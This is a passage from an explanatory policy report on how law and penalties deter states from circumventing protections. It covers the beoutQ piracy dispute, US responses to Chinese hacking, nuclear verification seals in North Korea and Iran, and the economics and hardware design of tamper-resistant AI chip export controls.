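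Saudi Arabia's appeal stopped WTO members from adopting the ruling. The appeal could not be heard because the United States had blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, leaving it with too few members to decide a case. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2020) applies the phrase to the Saudi appeal. Qatar proposed sending the appeal to arbitrators instead, but this never happened. Without an adopted ruling, Qatar could not ask the WTO to authorize trade retaliation.

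Qatar and Saudi Arabia reconciled in January 2021 and signed the Al-Ula Declaration with their neighbours. Cafes in Riyadh soon began showing beIN's channels, and Saudi Arabia lifted its ban that October. Mills reports in *Qatar, Saudi Arabia halt WTO efforts to resolve piracy broadcast dispute* that Qatar had agreed to end its legal cases connected with the dispute. A separate $1 billion arbitration claim made no progress after the agreement. In April 2022 Qatar told the WTO that it had agreed to terminate DS567 and would not seek adoption of the ruling, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

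Saudi Arabia also had a commercial reason to settle. Its sovereign wealth fund wanted to buy the Premier League football club Newcastle United for about £305 million. An earlier bid had collapsed in 2020 after critics raised the piracy of the league's matches. In October 2021, beIN said the Saudi ban had been its only objection to the sale, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar's beIN Sports says Saudi to lift ban, removing Newcastle takeover hurdle* (2021). The league approved the purchase the next day, but said it did so because the fund had shown it would keep the Saudi state separate from the club, according to Middle East Eye's *Newcastle takeover*.

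The ruling can't be why beoutQ left satellite television, because beoutQ's satellite signal had stopped in August 2019, ten months earlier. The WTO case was under way by then. USTR had also put Saudi Arabia on its Special 301 Priority Watch List that April because of beoutQ, according to Digital TV Europe's *beIN Media hails US government reports slamming beoutQ* (2019). Either might have persuaded Saudi officials to intervene quietly. But beoutQ told its customers that the interruption was for upgrades, and its boxes kept delivering pirated channels over the internet. Its operators may have stopped using satellites because they were too easy to trace. Football organizations had commissioned technical work that identified Arabsat's satellites as the source "without question", according to Digital TV Europe's *Football bodies identify Arabsat as source of beoutQ broadcasts* (2019).

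### Charging Chinese officers

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with breaking into the computers of five companies and a trade union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts, including economic espionage. One officer allegedly stole designs for nuclear plant pipes from Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Prosecutors also alleged that the army assigned another officer to build a secret database about the steel industry for a state-owned company. They were accusing a government of hacking, rather than of sheltering hackers.

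When the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). None of the five has stood trial, but American prosecutors kept using the method. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, count 23 further sets of charges against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria.

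Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, argue that US indictments of Chinese hackers did China far too little harm to matter. A few officers could no longer travel safely, while Chinese companies gained secrets worth billions. Announcing a theft and then failing to punish it may even encourage other countries to steal, because it suggests that the victim can't or won't retaliate.

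Indictments may also serve purposes other than deterring China's leaders. *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Bund, 2020) compares the 2014 charges with those brought in 2020 over the theft of Americans' records from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Bund argues that American officials had come to use indictments to address other audiences too. An indictment sets out detailed evidence, which can persuade allies to join a protest and help companies recognize an attack. Indictments can bring these benefits without an arrest, but the benefits aren't evidence that China hacked less.

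### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In August 2015, weeks before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, American newspapers reported that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. During the visit, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement was not legally binding and did not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could still hack an American defence contractor to help China's army, and investigators might be unable to tell whether a company later received the stolen files.

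Recorded hacking did fall. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China and found that they had broken into about 60 networks in February 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. FireEye said the decline began in mid-2014, so the understanding can't have started it. The indictment came around then, and James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert in Washington, said in November 2015 that the charges had had "an amazing effect in China".

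The decline has several other possible explanations. Goldsmith and Williams think it more likely that Chinese hackers had learned to hide better, and that Xi's anti-corruption campaign had stopped officers from hacking on the side for money. *Attribution by Indictment* cites a newspaper report from late 2015 that China was moving commercial hacking from the army to a civilian agency. If the new hackers were more careful, FireEye's count would have fallen even without a drop in theft.

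The evidence against lasting compliance is stronger. American indictments in 2017 and 2018 described commercial break-ins after Xi's promise, and by late 2018 American officials were reporting that such theft was again at full strength. The understanding may have reduced hacking for a year or two but did not end it.

### Tariffs over technology transfer

In August 2017 USTR opened an investigation of China under section 301, which can lead to tariffs. In March 2018 it concluded that China pressured foreign companies to hand over technology in return for permission to operate there, and that it supported hacking of their trade secrets. From July 2018 the United States imposed tariffs that eventually covered about $370 billion of Chinese goods a year, and China retaliated with its own tariffs.

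China then passed a statute, effective in January 2020, that forbade officials to force foreign investors to transfer technology. That month, in the "Phase One" trade agreement, China also promised not to pressure companies into such transfers and to treat hacking as a way of stealing trade secrets. The tariffs probably contributed to these changes, because the agreement was negotiated to prevent further tariff increases.

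Changing the text of a law was easier than changing how officials behaved. An official can still delay a permit to pressure a company, and the company may not complain for fear of losing its Chinese business. USTR's 2024 review of the tariffs found that China had kept many of the practices and that hacking had continued, in some cases getting worse. Part of the problem, as Goldsmith and Williams saw in 2018, was that President Trump also wanted the tariffs to reduce the trade deficit and open Chinese markets, so China could not expect them to end if it only stopped stealing secrets.

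Tariffs also hurt the country that imposes them, and American importers paid most of the cost of the US tariffs on Chinese goods. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled that these tariffs violated trade rules. The United States blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case. Saudi Arabia had done the same with a ruling against it three months earlier.

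### Sanctions on hackers and their companies

Financial sanctions go further than the Entity List, which mainly restricts a company's supplies. They freeze a target's U.S. property and usually bar Americans from doing business with the target. Since April 2015 the Treasury has been able to impose them for hacking. It soon used them against Iran, North Korea and Russia, but for years it did not use them against China for commercial theft. In 2018 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked a proposal to do so because he feared it would derail trade talks, according to a Washington Post report that Goldsmith and Williams cite.

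The Treasury later sanctioned several Chinese companies that allegedly hacked for the government. In January 2025 it sanctioned one of them, Sichuan Juxinhe, for its alleged part in Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Seven months later, security agencies from 13 countries warned that the campaign was continuing around the world. Sanctions on a contractor may have little effect if its main customer is the Chinese government, which can keep paying it in yuan. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United States had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, again to protect a trade truce.

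### How Russia and Belarus loosened protection

Sanctions can also prompt a government to stop protecting foreigners' intellectual property. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Western companies stopped selling in Russia. News reports soon claimed that Russia had legalized piracy, often confusing proposals with laws.

| Country | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No compensation for patent owners from "unfriendly" countries when the government authorizes use of their inventions | Adopted March 2022 |
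| Russia | Imports of listed genuine goods without the brand owner's consent | Adopted March 2022; confirmed by statute in June |
| Russia | Payment of royalties to some foreign owners into restricted rouble accounts | Adopted May 2022 |
| Russia | No liability for using unlicensed software from countries that imposed sanctions | Proposed March 2022; apparently never enacted |
| Russia | Compulsory licences for films, music and software whose owners had left | Bill introduced August 2022; apparently never enacted |
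| Belarus | Use of software, films, music and broadcasts from "unfriendly" countries without the owner's consent | Enacted January 2023 |

The Russian patent measure applies only when the government has authorized a company to use the invention, which the law allows for purposes such as defence and public health. Compensation had been only 0.5% of the user's revenue before the government cut it to zero. The import measure covers genuine phones and car parts bought abroad, not counterfeits. None of the enacted Russian measures in the table repealed Russia's own ban on circumventing digital locks.

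Russian courts also continued to protect some Western rights owners. In March 2022 a judge in Kirov cited Western sanctions in rejecting a claim over the cartoon character Peppa Pig, but an appeal court reversed the decision that June.

Belarus went much further by making it legal to copy a foreign-owned program for a fee. The user pays the national patent office, and the state keeps the money if the owner doesn't claim it within three years. Belarus does not belong to the WTO, so TRIPS does not bind it, although it has joined the WIPO Copyright Treaty. A company that sells software by subscription can still refuse to activate it in Minsk or send it updates, so users may also have to break its technical restrictions.

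WTO rules allow a country to suspend intellectual-property protection as retaliation, but only with permission. After a dispute over online gambling, Antigua won permission to suspend up to $21 million a year of American intellectual-property rights, though it does not appear to have done so. Russia and Belarus acted without permission. Russia also had less to fear from trade penalties than most WTO members, because many of its trading partners had already imposed them.

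### When pressure worked

The best precedent is the American campaign against CD piracy in China. In 1995 the United States threatened 100% tariffs on about $1 billion of Chinese goods because factories in southern China were pressing pirated discs. China promised to act and closed some plants. When piracy continued, the United States threatened tariffs on a further $2 billion of goods in 1996, and China closed 15 factories. The United States tied each threat to one demand, and its officials could check whether a particular factory had shut. Pirated discs did not disappear, because pirates later moved much of their production to Hong Kong and Macau.

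China gave up little by closing the CD factories compared with the exports it stood to lose. Saudi Arabia also gave up little by unblocking beIN after it had made peace with Qatar, and it stood to gain the Newcastle purchase. Commercial hacking and technology transfer were much more valuable to China, which did not fully keep its promises about either.

Accusers also have to know whom to blame. Suppose a government expects a circumvention programme to be worth $2 billion. Other countries have an 80% chance of discovering it, a 50% chance of then proving who is responsible, and a 25% chance of then agreeing on sanctions that would cost the government $10 billion. The overall chance of sanctions is 10%, so the expected penalty is $1 billion, which is less than the programme is worth. If the other countries were certain to act once they had proof, the expected penalty would be $4 billion. These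 numbers are invented to illustrate why a huge threatened penalty may deter very little if the countries making the threat are divided.

Allies have been more willing to join in blaming a state than in penalizing it. In July 2021 the European Union, NATO and several other governments joined the United States in criticizing China over the hacking of Microsoft's email servers, but they did not impose sanctions for it. If only one country imposes a penalty, its companies suffer most from any retaliation, and the target can turn to other suppliers.

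Compliance is easiest to see when a government has to do something in public. Anyone in Riyadh could check whether beIN was back on the air, but nobody outside China could see whether its army had stopped breaking into computers or had become better at hiding it. American investigators had to infer the answer from the break-ins they found. Nuclear inspectors can do better where a state admits them, because they can examine their own seals and cameras.

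## Treaty bans on interfering with verification equipment

Anyone with pliers can cut the seal that a nuclear inspector puts on a container of uranium. The seal is meant to show the inspector whether someone has opened the container. Seals, cameras and sensors are all *verification equipment*, which, like the seal on an electricity meter, mainly raises p, the chance of getting caught.

Governments impose most of the laws described so far on other people, often exempting their own agencies. In an arms-control treaty, by contrast, the government itself promises not to interfere with verification equipment. If it breaks the promise, no prosecutor can charge it, and the other parties have to decide whether to protest, impose sanctions, leave the treaty or do nothing.

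### Satellites and missile signals

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It provided for no on-site inspections, so each country relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as *national technical means*. In Article XII, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" to defeat them. Neither could blind a satellite with a laser or hide a launcher under a roof, but a factory that already worked indoors could continue to do so.

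The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent for accepting this kind of monitoring and banning interference with it. The ban covered only monitoring consistent with international law, so it protected satellites but not spy planes flying over the other country.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set no penalties. The two governments discussed complaints in a joint commission, whose tasks included handling "unintended interference". Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

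START I, a 1991 treaty that cut both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, dealt with a more specific problem, the encryption of missile test data. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called *telemetry*, to engineers on the ground. Telemetry also helps a foreign listener work out what the missile can do, unless the country testing it encrypts the signal.

Article X of START I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, required each side to broadcast all its telemetry and later hand over recordings. It banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and storing the data in a capsule for later recovery. Copyright law protects encryption that guards an owner's work, but the treaty restricted it because it would have defeated the other side's monitoring.

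The ban allowed each country to encrypt or store the data on up to 11 test flights a year, and a flight on which it did both counted as two. Each side also chose what its missiles measured, so an unencrypted signal might still leave out something the other side wanted to know.

New START, which took effect in 2011, also provided for the exchange of telemetry recordings. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sending it telemetry. The United States could retaliate without going to a court or an international body, but this gave it no more information about Russian missiles.

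### What happens after a seal breaks

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept *safeguards*, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they are not diverting nuclear material to make weapons. Inspectors measure the material, seal it and film it so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. They call the unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*. If a camera stops recording for a month, inspectors can measure the material again, but if someone has moved or processed it, they may never reconstruct what happened.

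The IAEA treats interference with its equipment as a breach of the country's agreement to accept safeguards. The response normally goes through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | What can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a broken seal or missing pictures | Inspectors | An accident, such as a power cut, may explain it |
| Asking for an explanation and access | IAEA staff | The country may stall or refuse |
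| Reporting to the Board of Governors | The IAEA's Director General | He may think that talks could still solve the problem |
| Finding the country in non-compliance | The Board, which has 35 member countries | Members may disagree about how serious the breach is |
| Referring the country to the UN Security Council | The Board | Members may want to leave more time for diplomacy |
| Demanding compliance or imposing sanctions | The Security Council | It needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto |

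The IAEA's statute provides that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that the Board nevertheless has considerable discretion over what counts as non-compliance and, in practice, over when to report it. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but put off the report three times before voting for it in September 2026.

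### North Korea, December 2002

North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in 1994 under an agreement with the United States. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site and monitored the freeze with seals and 15 cameras. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the fuel oil deliveries promised under the agreement soon stopped.

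On 12 December North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and threatened to remove them itself if the agency did not act quickly. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, replied the same day that this "would not be in compliance with the requirements of the safeguards agreement" and proposed a meeting of experts. North Korea answered that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States.

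According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December. The next day they cut all the seals and disabled the cameras at a pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. Over the following two days they did much the same at the plant that made fuel and the plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel.

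Inspectors at Yongbyon told ElBaradei about the first cuts on the day they happened, and the IAEA (2002) announced the removal of the pond's seals the same day. The North Koreans covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while inspectors watched. According to the IAEA, the inspectors left on 31 December, after North Korea ordered them out, and took the cut seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras with them.

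The cut seals were clear evidence of tampering, but they did not show that North Korea had extracted any plutonium. ElBaradei told the Board only that the agency could no longer verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

On 6 January 2003 the Board gave North Korea another chance to cooperate, but North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT on 11 January. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea argued that one day was enough because it had suspended its 1993 notice a day before it would have taken effect. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* notes that the NPT's members have issued no agreed statement on whether North Korea left.

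The Board referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February, 53 days after the first cuts. The Council expressed "concern" on 9 April but did not impose sanctions. Experts had told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that North Korea could extract weapons-grade plutonium from the rods within weeks. In January 2004, North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker that the rods were no longer in the pond. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

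Inspectors returned in July 2007 and sealed the site again, but after four and a half years without observations, they could only estimate how much plutonium North Korea had extracted. In 1994, North Korea had already hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from checking the fuel's history, which might have revealed whether the country had secretly made plutonium earlier. North Korea ended cooperation with the IAEA in April 2009, and the inspectors left again.

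### Iran's cameras

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It also accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, including cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the cameras' recordings, though it let the cameras keep running.

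Iran began removing monitoring equipment on 8 June 2022, as the IAEA's Board prepared to vote that day on criticizing it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day the IAEA announced that Iran was removing 27 cameras. These had been part of the 2015 nuclear deal, so removing them did not breach Iran's safeguards agreement. More than 40 cameras that the agreement did require stayed in place. A government can therefore remove some monitoring equipment without committing a safeguards breach that would send its case to the Security Council.

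Iran let the IAEA reinstall some cameras in 2023, but the agency reported that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production. Inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made, so they could not rule out that it had set some aside for a secret plant.

### The return of UN sanctions

The 2015 deal included a way around the Security Council veto, called *snapback*. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and Iran's allies could not veto their return.

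Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). Iran had removed the cameras more than three years earlier. The three countries complained of wider failures to keep the deal, so the sanctions were a response to more than tampering.

Russia and China consider the snapback invalid and argue that the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025. Although they could not veto the sanctions' return, they could hinder enforcement. By September 2026 the Security Council's sanctions committee had no chair and could not work, and Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to look for violations. On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft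 to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

### Iran after the bombing

The IAEA lost far more knowledge in 2025 than in 2022. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the unexplained uranium traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report published by Tabnak, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that arrangement in November, and another war began in February 2026.

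Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's yardstick if enriched further. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it hasn't been able to check. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. They have never seen the plant and still don't know exactly where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

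The IAEA Board voted 23 to three on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because he expected both countries to block any action (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

In November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). ElBaradei had said something similar about North Korea. The IAEA's statement isn't evidence that Iran has diverted anything. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

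Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Four Western governments, citing IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi, replied that no technical obstacle remained. A few days before their reply, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors must wait until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

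### Whether detection is worthless without enforcement

In a 1961 essay, *After Detection—What?*, the American defence strategist Fred Iklé asked why a government would fear getting caught if nothing happened afterwards. In that case F, the size of the punishment in the condition for circumvention, would be zero. North Korea fits his argument well. It cut the seals in front of witnesses, and the Security Council had nearly four years to act before the first nuclear test but imposed sanctions only after it.

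But besides punishing the cheater, other governments can use a warning to open negotiations, strengthen their defences or cut off supplies. These steps may reduce B, the benefit of cheating, even if F stays at zero.

Suppose a country needs eight weeks to extract plutonium from its used fuel. If inspectors learn on the first day that it has cut the seals, other governments have eight weeks to respond. If inspectors have no equipment at the site and visit every 13 weeks, a country that starts at a random time has a more than one-in-three chance of finishing before the next visit. A country that knows the schedule can start just after one visit and always finish before the next.

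Governments have sometimes used that time well. When North Korea unloaded its reactor in 1994, the United States pushed for sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former President Jimmy Carter then went to North Korea, and the negotiations that followed produced the freeze, which held for eight years at the sites the inspectors were watching. The IAEA could not force North Korea to comply in either 1994 or 2002, and the outcomes differed because of what other governments offered and threatened.

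The ABM Treaty is another example. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet Union denied any violation for years, while the United States insisted it would not conclude another treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar was gone. No court or sanctions committee was involved, but the Soviet Union wanted that treaty, and in 1989 it admitted the violation and then dismantled the radar.

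Acting on a warning can end the monitoring that provides warnings, as it did in Iran. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections that had tracked the country's uranium. Other governments now know less about the stockpile than before the attacks, so they are less likely to notice if Iran starts turning it into weapons.

Seals and cameras also work only where inspectors have installed them. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium at places inspectors had never visited, and the Board's 2025 finding against Iran concerned undeclared sites. A government that wants to cheat secretly has good reason to leave the seals alone and work somewhere else.

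## What law can add to chip restrictions when a state wants to break them

Avoiding a restriction on an AI chip is harder than avoiding a nuclear inspector's seals by working where there are none, because the government wants to use the chip itself. The government has to break the restriction or find chips without one. Law can't stop it from doing either inside its own borders, but it can make both more expensive.

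### The condition for a large stock of chips

The condition B > C + pF treats circumvention as a single job, but a government would be deciding about thousands of chips at once. Suppose it has n chips and would gain v from freeing each one. Breaking the restriction pays when

nv > K + kn + L

where K is the one-time cost of finding a method, k is the cost of applying it to each chip, and L is the loss the government expects other states to impose. The same condition works for a company if L stands for the fines, prison terms and blacklisting it expects. The gain v is the chip's advantage over the best alternative, so it falls if the buyer can get a similar chip elsewhere.

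The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Reseller | Cloud firm with foreign assets | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (n) | 500 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Total gain at $10,000 per chip (nv) | $5 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| One-time cost (K) | $100,000 | $20 million | $100 million |
| Total per-chip cost at $1,000 per chip (kn) | $500,000 | $20 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss (L) | $6 million | $400 million | $250 million |
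| Does breaking pay? | No | No | Yes |

The reseller buys a ready-made tool, so his technical costs are small and only the legal risk, L, deters him. L is a 20% chance of a $30 million fine, the civil maximum if he sold the chips for $30,000 each. He would go ahead if he thought the chance of being fined was below about 15%. A ban on selling tools could also stop him, because developing his own would cost $20 million, four times what he could gain.

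The cloud firm can afford its own engineers, but its L is a 10% chance of losing $4 billion in foreign data centres, customers and chip supplies. Any chance above 4% would deter it.

For the government, L is a 5% chance of sanctions costing $5 billion. Other states would have to raise that chance above 34% to make circumvention a net loss, which would require much more unity than they showed over Chinese hacking.

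### Why the cost per chip matters most

Dividing the condition by n gives

v > k + (K + L)/n

The government in the example spreads K and L over 200,000 chips, so they add $500 and $1,250 to the cost of each chip. With a million chips, they would add $100 and $250. But k stays the same however many chips the government has. If k rose above $8,250, freeing the 200,000 chips would cost more than it was worth, and if k reached $10,000, this would be true for any number of chips. L might grow with n, since a larger programme is harder to hide and more alarming to other states.

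Working on each chip separately also takes time. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a working life of around three years. A laboratory with 20 machines, each freeing one chip a day, would free about 22,000 chips in that time, or 11% of the government's stock.

Samar Ansari makes a similar point in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He accepts that a government laboratory could open and alter an individual chip, but thinks doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. He worries more about a government secretly planting a weakness during design or manufacture, because one change would affect a whole production run. A flaw in shared firmware would have the same effect, since k would fall almost to zero.

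How hard a restriction is to break also depends on its type. If each chip checks its own licence, the owner has to compromise every chip. A limit on how many chips can work together is weaker. O'Gara and colleagues think an owner might need to compromise only a few devices to link groups of chips that are supposed to stay separate.

### One country's rule or a shared promise

The legal force of a chip restriction depends heavily on whether the state using the chip has agreed to it.

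Suppose the United States makes a location check a condition of exporting chips, and China never agrees to it. Someone who disables the check may violate American export law, but if a Chinese state laboratory in Beijing disables it, China would not have broken any agreement. China could also order Chinese companies to disable the check, and they would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. The United States could respond with sanctions, but it could not tell its allies that China had breached a treaty.

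If both countries had agreed to the check, tampering would violate the agreement. Under the general law of treaties, if one country seriously breaches a two-country treaty, the other may suspend or end it. The agreement could also require each government to punish tampering by its own companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to outlaw private work on chemical weapons. A broad exception for national security, like the one Saudi Arabia invoked over beoutQ, would undo much of this.

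The two settings also need different hardware. O'Gara and colleagues call a device *tamper-resistant* if tampering costs more than some attackers can afford, and *tamper-evident* if an inspector can detect tampering quickly and cheaply. Tamper-evident chips are useful only if someone is allowed to inspect them. An agreement can give inspectors that right, as safeguards agreements do for the IAEA. Without one, the exporter usually learns only that a chip has stopped responding, so the chip has to be tamper-resistant.

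An agreement can also prevent one country from controlling the system alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that every country monitoring the manufacture of the chips publish its own list of the chips' cryptographic keys. Outsiders could then compare the lists for discrepancies.

A government might accept such checks in return for more chips. O'Gara and colleagues think exporters might relax their controls if they could reliably see how buyers used the chips, though they would probably need extremely high confidence first.

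Avellar and Grunewald see today's export checks as a chance to test tools for later agreements. But a government that spends years learning to defeat an American location check will know the check's weaknesses before negotiations begin.

### Suppliers that the law can still reach

Even if courts can't punish the government, it may depend on companies that they can.

| Company | What it can withhold | How the government might manage without it |
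|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | New chips, and operating licences if the chips need them | Buy through intermediaries or make its own chips |
| Distributor or reseller | Stock | Use a small reseller or a shell company |
| Shipper | Transport | Hide the cargo behind false labels and papers |
| Cloud operator | Access to chips in other countries | Rent through a company that hides its ownership |
| Repairer | Spare parts and skilled maintenance | Train its own technicians and strip parts from other chips |
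| Firmware supplier | Updates and fixes signed with its key | Keep using the old firmware |

The law can probably help most with chips rented through cloud operators. A government that rents chips in Malaysia can't open them in its own laboratory, and the operator can close the government's account immediately. The main task is to identify the customer. The November 2026 export rule already covers some of this renting. The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips if their use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, as Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

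Chip designers have less influence if they have already stopped selling. By December 2026, Nvidia had ended sales of the H200 to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Eastland. It had still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Threatening to withhold the best chips adds nothing to L if the buyer doesn't expect to receive them. Offering to resume sales if the buyer leaves the restrictions alone would give the buyer something to lose.

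Avellar and Grunewald note that only a few large distributors handle AI chips, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, but that there are many small resellers around the world. Regulators can monitor the distributors closely, but a government trying to get around the restrictions needs only one willing reseller. Shippers' records can help while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when signal checks provide little information because the chips are switched off.

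Repairers and firmware suppliers become more important after delivery. Some chips in any large cluster will fail, so a government cut off from parts would gradually lose computing power. Withholding firmware would do less harm if the chips ran well on the version they came with, and more if each new operating licence required the latest version. In that case, the supplier could fix a flaw that the government had been exploiting, and the government would have to find another.

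The Match Act, one of the measures attached to the defence bill, would press allies to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This would make it harder for China to replace restricted American chips with its own.

All these measures work better if regulators act quickly. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorizing chips over 5G mobile networks, describes smuggling cases in which investigators used shipping and payment records to trace the shipments months or years later. If a chip lasts three years and suppliers cut off the buyer after two, the buyer has already had most of the benefit.

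### Proposals for chips that resist tampering

The main proposals differ in what they assume a government could do to a chip. O'Gara and colleagues set one of the more demanding standards. They distinguish attackers who will spend little and fear discovery, those who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who don't care who finds out. They think hardware restrictions may be most valuable where legal remedies are unreliable, but a restriction there has to survive a determined attack with little help from the law.

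In the licensing design, a meter on the chip counts its work against each licence. The licence also carries the chip's identity number, so an owner can't use it on another chip. To discourage tampering, the chip could erase a key it needs to start up if someone opened its enclosure. But a cluster may contain thousands of chips, so even a low rate of false alarms could interrupt legitimate work. Electronic defences may also stop working when the power is off.

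James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would put the licence check in thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit would control something the chip needs, so an attacker with the right equipment would have to make thousands of precise alterations to unlock a single chip. The design directly aims to raise k. Petrie intended it mainly to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and considers stopping a government that openly attacks its own chips a more ambitious goal.

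Ansari calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. But he doubts that Petrie has left enough room in each one for protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disrupt its operation. Nobody has built the design and tested it against physical attacks.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely less on the chip. They assume that the attackers are well-resourced governments and that most of the technical methods need years of work. They argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, as long as the country let them in. The problem then becomes political, since the country could end the protection by expelling the inspectors.

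Baker and colleagues go further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), where they say they think restrictions built into AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, because the same chip has to run the AI computations and verify them. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues suggest separate verification hardware, which engineers could design for security without also having to make it fast at AI work.

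Stored records can also deter a government that wants to hide its cheating, though not one willing to cheat openly. *Technical Options* describes software that would check from a chip's activity whether its owner was following the rules. An owner could keep adjusting forbidden work until it passed the check, but inspectors could later run better software on the old records. The government would therefore have to evade future versions of the software as well.

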